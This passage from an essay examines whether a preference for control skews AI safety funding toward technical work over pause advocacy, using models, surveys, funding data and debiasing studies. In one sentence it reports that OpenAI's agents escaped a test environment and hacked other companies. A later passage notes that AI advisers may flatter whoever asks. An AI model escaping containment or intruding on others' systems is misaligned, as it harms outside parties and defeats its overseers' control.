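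Technical work and a pause can also make each other more effective. Dung and Mai point out that the safest techniques may be too costly for companies that fear falling behind, and that political action could make them more willing to pay. Let *t* and *r* be the fractions of their ceilings that T and R reach, and suppose that working on both adds another *m* × *t* × *r* points. The best amount to spend on T becomes

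50 + 25 ln((8 + *m*)/(12 + *m*))

If *m* is 10, this is 45.0 units. An unbiased funder who overlooked the connection would still spend 39.9 units and lose 0.08 points. A funder who overlooked it but had a 15% control premium would spend 43.4 units and lose 0.01 points, so removing the bias without correcting the model would make the result worse.

Some technical work might do harm. The forum post *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and officials can see from those they overlook or do not understand. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they can see remains unsolved, so solving the visible problems may bring the release forward and leave less time for the hidden ones. The post concludes that work on highly visible problems has little value or even makes things worse, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good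 as solving it.

One commenter was suspicious of any argument against doing something good because other people might respond badly. The post also describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving visible problems in current models can build the knowledge researchers need to solve less visible ones later. The post's argument also works only if companies would delay a release over an unsolved problem. If they would release the AI anyway, solving the problem makes that release safer.

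If earlier releases cancelled 3 of the 8 points that T could add, the best amount to spend on it would fall from 39.9 units to 28.1. If they cancelled more than 8, the best amount would be zero. Small biases would then no longer be nearly harmless, because every unit a biased funder moved to T would increase the risk.

### When many people share a bias

No single funder controls the whole field's budget. Suppose instead that 100 people each control one unit and divide it in the proportions they think best for the field. If half of them think T is twice as effective as it is and the other half make the same mistake about R, their mistakes cancel out, so T gets 39.9 units and the field loses nothing. If three quarters overrate T and a quarter overrate R, T gets 48.5 units and the field loses 0.11 points. If everybody overrates T, the loss is 0.44 points.

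People whose work leads them to favour different strategies may therefore do less damage together than their individual biases suggest. This holds only if they control roughly equal amounts of money and effort. In a field with ten alignment researchers for every campaigner, the campaigners' bias would offset little of the researchers' opposite bias.

An unbiased funder who moves last can sometimes correct the overall split. If people who overrate T twofold control 60 units, they spend 34.3 on it, and the funder can restore the best split by putting 5.5 of the remaining 40 units into T and 34.5 into R. If the others control 80 units, they spend 45.8 on T, which is already more than the best split gives it. Giving all of the last 20 units to R still leaves a loss of 0.05 points. The funder also has to know how the others spent their money and be right that they are the biased ones.

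When people in a group all dislike risk, their choices can leave the group certain to do worse. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Both people dislike the thought of achieving nothing, so they choose safe projects and together save four lives while doing some harm. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have been certain to save four lives without doing any harm. Researchers could face the same choice with two alignment projects that rest on opposite assumptions about how AI will develop.

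## What the field's stated priorities show

If people in AI safety overrate technical work because they control it, we should expect them to ask for more of it. But in February 2026, most of the 59 people who answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security asked for something other than technical work. The summit is a small meeting for leaders of groups that work on threats to humanity's survival.

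### What leaders want more of

The organisers asked respondents to pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China-US relations were picked most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, picked by only 15% of respondents, or about nine people. If everyone had picked three sub-fields at random, about 21% would have picked each one.

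The four top-ranked options all depend on persuading governments, companies or the public, so people who simply favoured what they control should have ranked them lower. Respondents also rated whether various dangers deserved less or more effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that alignment research addresses most directly, and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power.

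These answers count against the simple prediction, but a biased person could have given them. The survey asked where additional resources should go, not how to divide the total. Suppose the best split gives technical work 50% of the field's money, a biased leader believes the right figure is 60%, and the field currently spends 70%. The leader will ask for more advocacy despite overrating technical work. Answering a survey also takes little effort, and someone who ticks "advocacy" may never fund or join a campaign.

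The respondents' jobs also matter, because a control bias would lead people who run policy organisations to ask for more policy work. The published results compare respondents by how soon they expect human-level AI, but do not compare technical researchers with policy staff.

One reader of the results argued that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of views, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The reader also objected that they had promoted memos about AI-enabled seizures of power and then polled the people who had read them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Another reader named five groups with distinct views, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups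 were decently represented.

The first critic also suspected that respondents had understood the question about dangers in different ways. Some may have imagined the whole field growing, so that every danger could deserve more, and others a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another. This makes the −0.14 hard to interpret, but it matters less for the list of sub-fields, because respondents could pick only three.

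Neither question had a separate category for a pause. One respondent wanted to add such a category and give it "much more". Supporters of a pause could have picked advocacy or China-US relations, but so could people who oppose a pause and want only transparency laws or better diplomacy. The survey therefore cannot show how many leaders want to slow AI down.

### Where people and money go

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most recent count of staff by type of work, estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on everything else, mostly policy research and governance. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical work's share therefore fell from 75% to about 55%, although some of the change may come from counting more organisations.

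Of the 500, 79 work for groups that the author classes as advocacy, including 20 at Pause AI. This could explain the survey's results without any bias, because another 79 advocates would double the staff of those groups, while another 79 technical researchers would add only 13% to theirs. Leaders who expect diminishing returns might value technical work more overall and still want the next recruits to work in advocacy.

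The count relies on intuitive guesses for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Several commenters thought the figures for AI companies were too low. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting models so that they behave as intended. Adding 500 people to the technical side would raise its share to about 69%. But companies also need this work to sell their products, so it is debatable how much of it belongs in the count. Using a narrower definition, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

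Money is harder to sort by strategy. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the field's largest funder reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. These totals combine technical safety, security and field-building, and the announcement gives no total for policy. The grants it names are mostly technical:

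- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress
- $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

Other large funders have different priorities. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the Astralis Foundation, which supports governance and international cooperation and aims to give around $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of its money, wants to restrict AI with measures such as speed limits and off-switches. The fund also set aside $2–4 million for a separate round on human self-enhancement and empowerment.

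The 2026 estimates in Manifund's list add up to about $1.85 billion, although the list counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half, so a few dozen grantmakers largely decide how the field's money is divided. They don't run the experiments or campaigns they fund, so they have no obvious reason to favor whichever they would rather do themselves.

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) separates the strategies, but its latest annual comparison is for 2023. The grants it itemises for that year came to $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance. Technical work therefore received 57%, close to its share of staff, but the split may have changed a lot since, because the Resolution grant alone is almost four times the two sums combined. Manifund's Trace database covers $2.8 billion in grants, but it can't settle the question because Manifund warns that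 AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some of the totals are guesses.

Advocacy seems to get little money. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, written for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and found that advocacy aimed at getting policies adopted was neglected. Quick estimates put its funding at less than a tenth of research funding. However, grant lists miss some political spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes how Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, passes money to political action committees without naming its donors.

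The leaders therefore favoured work that is currently small. This doesn't show that they spend money against their own advice, because most of them don't control the large budgets and the most recent breakdown of grants is from more than two years before the survey.

### From a few interviews to an open letter

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) gives some idea of how people in the field used to talk about a pause. It draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three thought advocating a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. One of the critics, Nora Belrose, argued that researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models during a pause, that AI might advance more abruptly afterwards, and that some developers would move to places with looser rules.

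Three interviewees said that the field had long underestimated public campaigning and governance. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to a mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected motivated reasoning, in which people had persuaded themselves that work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. Her explanation resembles the simple prediction, but people can enjoy work that someone else directs, and Elmore was describing her opponents.

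McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so most interviewees' views on a pause are unknown. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since argued for a halt, was available to take part.

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed.

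A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

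The letter fits poorly with a strong preference for control. Company employees can slow their own company more directly than almost anyone else, yet they asked for a system that would depend on governments and rivals. The practical reason, experts told Nolan, is that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors. But signing a letter is easy, and some of the tools would be technical projects the signatories could build themselves.

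The letter and the interviews cannot measure a change of opinion. McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity. The letter's signatories signed voluntarily, and nobody counted the employees who declined to sign.

### Other reasons for a technical tilt

Technical staff still outnumber everyone else in the field, and there are few advocates. Several things other than a control bias could explain this, and each would lead to different predictions.

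Training is the most obvious alternative explanation for the preference for technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in the 2025 count, and the training available mostly produces researchers. If people choose technical work because their training makes them better at it, they should still prefer it when a manager chooses every task, whereas if they want control, the preference should weaken. A policy project that they directed themselves might then become more attractive, even if it made less use of their skills.

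Employers' interests could also affect researchers' stated views. Some of McLean's interviewees worried that researchers at AI companies want their own company to win the race, and that contracts limit what they can say about it. This explanation predicts that two researchers with equal freedom and similar projects will disagree about a pause if only one holds shares in an AI company. It also predicts that people's views will shift after they leave such a company, even if they continue the same research with the same freedom. A control bias would not predict either of these differences. The July letter is some evidence against this explanation, though employees may find a slowdown easier to support if it would also bind their competitors.

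People may instead favour work that produces results they can show to others. Someone developing a mathematical theory of AI has as much control over the work as someone running experiments, but has less to show each month. A preference for visible results would therefore favour experiments over theory, whereas a control bias would not. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes how abstract research on idealised agents faded after 2021 as donors lost interest, which fits a preference for visible results better than a control bias. But the donors may have been right to lose interest. Evan Hubinger told McLean that theory had once been the best work available, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that experiments had since become much more useful.

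Measurability also affects the evidence about the field. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", such as topics people can already write a paper about. Campaigns and private advice to officials leave fewer public records, so lists of published work would look mostly technical even if people divided their time evenly between these activities and technical research.

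Tax rules also discourage US donors from funding lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, which can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates, but they cannot deduct gifts to groups that lobby freely. For a donor with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift costs about $659,000 after federal tax if it goes to a charity, and the full $1 million if it goes to a lobbying group. Since 2026, however, donors have received no deduction for the first 0.5% of their income that they give to charity, so someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 pays the same for either kind of gift.

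If tax rules explain the tilt, donors below that threshold should be more willing to fund lobbyists than donors above it, whereas a control bias would produce no such difference. Tax rules cannot be the whole explanation, because some charities that campaign on AI risk without relying on lobbying also say they are short of money. Large funders may avoid controversial campaigns to protect their reputations.

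Finally, people may have concluded from the evidence that technical work is more tractable. That judgement, like Greenblatt's advice to work on Plans C and D, should shift when the political outlook changes, whereas a wish for control would not. In the Summit survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more effort against misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Nothing suggests that the two groups differed in how much control they had, so their beliefs may explain the difference. This is only a hint, because the question was about a danger rather than a strategy.

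A sincere estimate can still be too high because people overrate their own influence. To detect that error, investigators need to know whether the estimate changes when somebody else does the work.

### An experiment that could separate them

In real careers, control usually comes together with skill, pay and feedback, so another opinion survey would not rule out the competing explanations. An experiment could vary control while holding the other factors constant.

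The participants would be alignment researchers, campaigners, policy staff and grantmakers. Each would read about a technical project and a political campaign without learning who would carry them out. They would estimate each one's chance of success and how much another $100,000 would add to the chance of a good outcome. Asking for these estimates first matters because, as Benoît and colleagues found, people exaggerate their odds when a higher estimate could win them control.

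The experimenters would then adjust what the money buys in one project until, by the participant's own estimates, the money would add equally to both projects, much as Freundt and colleagues matched pairs of lotteries. Next, a computer would randomly assign one project to the participant's own team or to an equally capable team elsewhere. Participants would see their original estimates again and be told that the estimates hold no matter which team does the work. They would divide the $100,000 between the projects, then say privately whether they still believed the estimates.

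| Response when the participant's own team gets the project | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gives it more money and privately raises the estimates | Overestimating one's own influence, or knowing that the team is unusually good |
| Gives it more money but keeps the same estimates | Wanting control |
| Divides the money the same way whoever does the work | No control bias |

Participants in the last row might still favour the technical project regardless of who does it. Greater tractability could not explain this preference, since they consider the marginal effects equal. The experimenters could then vary whether results arrive within a month or after years, and compare people who hold shares in AI companies with those who don't. In another version, the participant's team would do the work while an outsider made every decision, which would separate the wish to decide from the wish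 to do the work.

The grant should not pay anyone's salary, or participants might favour their own team for the money. It could buy computing time for the technical project and advertising for the campaign.

The field's small size makes it hard to recruit enough participants. Suppose the amounts that people give a project have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. If each participant saw only one version, they would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 800 from a field of roughly 1,100. Showing everyone both versions, using different pairs of projects, would be better. About 125 participants would then be enough if the difference between a person's two answers had a standard deviation of 20 points.

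## Which corrections have evidence behind them

Better evidence won't change the mind of a funder who already has the right figures and just wants to stay in charge, so anyone hoping to correct a choice first has to find out whether it was a mistake.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

Economists have several ways of identifying choices that could be improved. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, using experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, who knew exactly what the person wanted and calculated perfectly, would have chosen differently. People make such choices because they misunderstand their options, or understand them but still fail to pick the one that suits them best. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could show that a fully informed person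 has the wrong goals.

The usual method is to check that people understand their options. In the main experiment, 999 people faced choices such as a fixed sum or a chance of winning $30, and filled in a table of each option's possible payments and their odds. Those who filled in the table just before choosing took the fixed sum 74% of the time, although it paid more on average in only half of the tasks. Confusion does not seem to explain their caution, because they took the fixed sum 75% of the time when they filled in the table correctly and 67% when they made an error.

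However, the check misses many mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues also set tasks that involved no chance, where people could work out which option paid more with some arithmetic. A substantial share of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in their tables correctly.

Another method is to treat low confidence as a sign of a poor decision, but people often reported low confidence because the gamble might not pay off or because the two options seemed about equally good. A donor who is "only 20% confident" about funding a pause campaign may likewise mean that the campaign will probably fail, yet be quite sure it is the best use of the money. A foundation that sent every low-confidence grant back for review would mostly send back grants that were unlikely to succeed.

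The last method is to check whether people make the same pattern of choices in a setting where it is plainly wrong. People who avoided gambles also tended to avoid the equivalent options in tasks without chance, which suggests that the same error caused both. But much of the resemblance came from people who had mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones, and it mostly disappeared among those who had understood them. The two newer methods also contradicted each other, because matching patterns implied that caution was the mistake, while low confidence implied that a lack of caution was.

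For AI safety, a person's own stated aim is therefore the safest standard for judging their choices. Nobody can prove that a funder is wrong to want control, but if the funder has written that the money should reduce the chance of catastrophe as much as possible, a colleague can point out that a particular grant conflicts with that aim. Bernheim and colleagues add that labelling a sound choice a mistake is worse than missing a bad one, especially when somebody will use the label to overrule people. The colleague should therefore describe the conflict and let the funder respond.

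### Letting people revise their choices

Psychologists have tried this since *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), in which Slovic and Tversky tested the sure-thing principle. The principle holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect which of them a person chooses. Most people violate it when they bet on Ellsberg's urn. A yellow ball loses both bets when the choice is between red and black, and wins both when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Yellow should therefore make no difference, and someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

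Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a different pair of choices that tests the same principle. They showed each person an argument against their position, then let them choose again. The most common response was still to break the principle. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but people are about as resistant to changing their choices when they play for real money.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by starting with general rules for making decisions. They paid people to say which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many people revised their choices to follow the rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments of either kind. People may find a rule more convincing when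 they consider it in the abstract than when someone uses it to show them that they have just chosen badly.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement and presented some of the choices in more than one way. For example, one version might describe a gamble in two stages, while another gave only the overall odds. When a student's answers differed, the student saw both, had to say whether it made sense for them to differ, and could change either answer, both or neither.

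Among the 237 students who repeated the process two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Circular rankings, in which a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%.

People may revise an answer just because an experimenter draws attention to it. To check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students changed those only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent pairs. They were therefore not changing answers at random, but they could still have guessed that the experimenters wanted consistency. How long the improvement lasts is also unclear, because the final figures come after a second round of revision.

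Consistency does not favour any particular strategy. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that revising made students more or less cautious on average, though their estimates were imprecise. Suppose a donor would fund a campaign described as raising the chance of a treaty from 10% to 12%, but would reject the same campaign described as lowering the chance of no treaty from 90% to 88%. Most donors would want to correct this inconsistency once they saw it, and they could do so by either funding the campaign or rejecting it.

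### Showing the odds and sharing the decision

A simpler correction is to show people the estimated odds as they choose. The evidence that this reduces the wish for control is weak. In the quiz experiment, the 22 students who never estimated any odds bet on themselves slightly more often than those who could see their own estimates. Owens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, which seems to be one-sided, since a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.12. Both p-values assume the choices were independent, although each student made up to 15. The 22 students also saw the puzzles while choosing, which may have made them more hopeful about their own.

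There is better evidence that showing people the odds corrects their beliefs. In Chodzyńska and Polak's card lottery, students who had seen the true chance of winning were much less overoptimistic than those who had not. But the experimenters knew the true chance, whereas a grantmaker can show only an estimate. If that estimate comes from the applicant, showing it may just make an inflated figure more persuasive.

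A funder could also give up control to a rule instead of a person. In the experiment by Estache and colleagues, students no longer insisted on their own answer when the alternative was a lottery between their answer and their partner's, but the lottery probably lowered their winnings. It uses the partner's answer only half the time, so even someone who chooses it whenever the partner is better gets only half the benefit of deferring completely. By their own estimates, students who could defer completely should have done so 46% of the time, but they did so only 34% of the time. If they deferred in the right cases, they got nearly three quarters of the benefit, and perhaps more, since people mostly refuse to defer when little is at stake.

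A foundation should therefore ask a grantmaker to follow the better-informed adviser completely, and offer a compromise only if the grantmaker refuses. Because money can be divided, the grantmaker and adviser could agree in advance to split any disputed sum equally between their preferred projects instead of choosing one at random. Nobody has tested whether people accept this as readily as the students in Estache and colleagues' study accepted the lottery.

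### Asking what would have happened anyway

The best-tested correction targets the mistake people make in the light-bulb task, where they press the button so often that they never see what the bulb does by itself. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, taught teenagers to look for that missing information. Their participants were 62 volunteers at a technology summer camp, who may have been unusually interested in science.

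Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, then took the lesson to 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. Instructors first gave pupils a metal ring that supposedly improved their physical and mental abilities, and had them do puzzles and exercises with it. About 90% of the pupils thought the ring worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed that it did nothing and explained what a fair test would have looked like. For instance, one can't tell whether a cold remedy works without knowing how many people recover without it.

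The comparison must also be fair. The instructors asked pupils to imagine testing a fertiliser by using it on a plantation in rainy Bilbao and comparing the results with an untreated plantation in the Sahara. A grantmaker makes the same mistake if it funds the strongest applicants and credits the grants when they outperform those it rejected.

Afterwards, the pupils played a doctor who could give an invented drug to each of 40 patients. In one version, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Trained pupils rated this useless drug 0.48 standard deviations less effective than untrained pupils did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained pupil would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen untrained one about 63% of the time. Both groups recognised a drug that really worked, so the training did not simply make pupils sceptical of everything.

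Six months later, Martínez and colleagues tested 353 pupils with a story about injecting aliens. The difference had shrunk to 0.27 standard deviations. An earlier objection, made in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, was that the original training and test were too similar to show that people could use the lesson elsewhere. The alien story partly addresses this, although the new test had the same structure as the old one.

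Part of the improvement came from trained pupils giving the useless drug less often during the test. They gave it to 52.8% of patients, compared with 65.5% for untrained pupils, and so saw more recoveries without it.

Adults can improve with much less. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave some of 200 online participants a short written instruction to find out whether a treatment worked by comparing patients who received it with patients who didn't. They told others to cure as many patients as possible. The first group overrated a useless treatment less than the second. The instruction changed both the goal and the method, so either could explain the result.

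In two earlier experiments, Vinas and colleagues offered people up to £2 for an accurate answer, on top of a £1 fee. The offer made no difference, whether people heard about it before treating any patients or just before giving their judgement. This counts against Filippin and Crosetto's suggestion that money removes the illusion of control, at least when people have to work out for themselves whether an action works. Paying grantmakers for accuracy may achieve little unless somebody also shows them what to compare.

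Vinas and colleagues also told some participants that they had plenty of money for treatment and others that money was tight. In the first two experiments, people with plenty treated more patients and overrated the useless treatment more. In the third, the budget made no clear difference to participants' beliefs. If the pattern carries over, the rapid growth of AI safety funding could make funders' beliefs less accurate, since a funder who can afford to support nearly every promising project rarely sees how one does without support.

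A funder can recover some of that information by asking rejected applicants a year later what they did instead. Drawing lots among borderline applicants is even better. If a funder has 20 applications of similar quality and money for ten, choosing at random barely affects the quality of the work it funds, and the ten who miss out can be fairly compared with the ten who are funded. With only 20 applicants, a funder could detect only a large effect, so funders would need to pool several rounds. Even then, they would learn whether grants lead to more research or more meetings with officials, but not whether these reduce the risk of catastrophe.

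### General training and group decisions

Broader courses on bias have also done well, but they have mostly dealt with other biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about errors such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced the biases by roughly a third immediately, and the reduction was still about a quarter at least two months later. The videos' effect was smaller at first but lasted just as well.

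Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether such training works when people are not thinking about bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), 290 graduate students took the training either before or after working on a business case modelled on the space shuttle Challenger launch, without knowing that the case was part of a study. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first impression.

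A researcher who looks only for evidence that technical work succeeds might benefit from this training, but neither study measured a preference for control or an aversion to unknown odds.

Discussion seems to affect how people respond to unknown odds. Keck, Diecidue and Budescu found in *Group decisions under ambiguity* (2014) that groups were more often neutral about unknown odds than individuals, and that individuals became more neutral after talking with others. Both people who had been drawn to unknown odds and people who had avoided them moved towards neutrality. This is an advantage for AI safety, because it is unclear whether unknown odds attract or repel people when success is unlikely.

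A grant committee might therefore handle an uncertain campaign more evenly than a single grantmaker. But discussion cannot correct an error that everyone shares. Six alignment researchers who all overrate technical work would probably reassure one another. So a committee should include people from other fields, and its members should write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's.

### Forecasts from people with nothing to control

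People who will not run a project have no reason to exaggerate its chances of success in order to control it. They may still forecast badly, but training can help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports on a four-year forecasting tournament in which volunteers predicted world events. In each year, volunteers who took a training module of about an hour were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers. The module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

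Such forecasts suit questions that have an answer within a year or so, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill. It is harder to forecast how much a grant would change the chance of an outcome, which is what a funder needs to know. Suppose a campaign would raise a bill's chances by 0.8 percentage points. If one forecaster estimates the chance with the campaign and another estimates it without, and each is typically wrong by 3 points, the difference between their estimates will typically be wrong by 4.2 points, about five times the effect the funder wants to measure.

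Having the same person answer both questions is better because most of their errors then cancel out. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the difference falls to 1.3 points. Averaging the answers of ten such forecasters would reduce it to 0.4, provided they did not all make the same mistake. The campaign either gets its grant or doesn't, so the funder will see only one of the two outcomes and nobody can fully score these forecasts.

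### One at a time or side by side

The corrections can work against each other. Putting two options side by side makes it obvious when one has better odds, and students in the quiz experiment almost always took the better bet when the gap was large. But Fox and Tversky found that direct comparison can also make people more averse to unknown odds. A table comparing a technical project that dependably yields 0.05 points with a pause campaign that could yield 0 to 0.16 might help a funder who overvalues control but put off one who dislikes ambiguity.

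One way round this is to separate estimating from comparing. Different people could assess each strategy without seeing the other strategies, and give an average and a range. The funder would then compare the averages, 0.05 and 0.08, before looking at the ranges. The funder should still see the ranges, because some donors have defensible reasons to care about them and because a made-up range deserves less trust than one based on past campaigns.

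No experiment seems to have tested this order. Separate assessment also doesn't always work. Arlo-Costa and Helzner found strong ambiguity aversion in people who had seen only one bet.

### Asking an AI system

An AI adviser has no career in alignment research to protect, and people seem more willing to hand decisions to AI than to another person. But it might reproduce human biases from its training text. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They gave each model two versions of a management decision that differed only in a detail meant to trigger the bias, and scored the change in its answer from −1 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.15 for the illusion of control, compared with 0.60 for anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number). They did not test for ambiguity aversion.

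Those models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. Forecasting results are more relevant, because they measure how accurate a system's judgements are. In a summer 2026 comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the best AI systems was statistically tied with a team of professional forecasters. A funder who can't afford professionals therefore has good reason to ask AI systems about bills, elections and research milestones. The result is much weaker evidence that AI systems can judge how far a grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, since nobody can check such answers.

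An AI system may also favour one side, either because the companies that train the strongest models would have to slow down under a pause or because the system agrees with whoever is asking. To check, a funder can use Malberg and colleagues' method and submit the same proposal many times in separate conversations, attributing it to the funder's own team in half of them and to an equally capable team elsewhere in the rest. Any consistent difference in the estimates would show that the system is responding to who has control. A similar test could replace a range of odds with its average.

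### Advice written for AI safety

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), by Davies and Roy-Stang, applies research on about 20 biases to people who develop, study or regulate AI. Its section on the illusion of control is mainly about control over AI systems. The section warns that developers, particularly those racing competitors, may overestimate how predictable a system is and so test it too little. The paper does not discuss whether people prefer strategies they control, and it has no section on ambiguity aversion.

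To correct the illusion of control, Davies and Roy-Stang recommend showing people how their own thinking can go wrong and then teaching them how scientists establish causes. Martínez and colleagues tested this approach on schoolchildren. They report that adults don't always need the first step, so a foundation could probably skip it.

Davies and Roy-Stang also suggest that organisations get evaluations from people outside a project and keep people with conflicts of interest out of decisions. Both should help counter a preference for control, whatever its cause. They also recommend recording the reasons for a forecast before the outcome is known, so that people can't later persuade themselves that they expected it.

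None of this evidence comes from AI safety organisations, and Davies and Roy-Stang call for field tests there. They propose an experiment in which people work with AI systems that follow instructions 100%, 90%, 80% of the time and so on, then rate how much control they had. If the experiment covered the whole range, it could also show whether people underrate their control when they have a lot of it, as participants did in earlier experiments.

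### A procedure for a funder

In this table, "tested" means experiments found that the step reduces the error, though none of those experiments involved AI safety funders. "Extrapolated" means experiments support something similar, and "untested" means the step rests on reasoning alone.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Before reading any proposals, write down what the money is for. | Untested |
| 2. For each proposal, write down what would probably happen without the grant, next to what would happen with it. | Tested, on pupils and online participants judging invented treatments |
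| 3. Ask outside forecasters or AI systems for the chances of the main intermediate steps, with and without the grant, before they see the applicant's figures. | Extrapolated from forecasts of public events |
| 4. Have different people assess each strategy separately, then compare the average effects on the same final outcome, and look at the ranges last. | Extrapolated from bets that people priced separately; the order is untested |
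| 5. Ask whether the grant would be the same size if an equally good team elsewhere did the work. If not, ask the grantmaker to explain the difference or revise the grant. | Extrapolated from students who revised inconsistent choices |
| 6. If the grantmaker still rejects a better-informed adviser's choice, divide the disputed money by a formula agreed in advance. | Extrapolated from one experiment with a lottery |
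| 7. Draw lots among borderline applicants of similar quality, and follow up both those who receive grants and those who don't. | Untested as a way to correct funders' beliefs |

Steps 1, 2 and 5 take a few hours and suit any donor. The others take more work, and a funder who divides a large budget among several strategies may gain little from them if the only problem is a modest control premium. In the earlier budget model, such a premium wasted almost none of the budget. The other steps are more likely to be worthwhile when a funder may have misjudged a strategy's effect by a factor of two, or has to make one large grant that cannot be divided.
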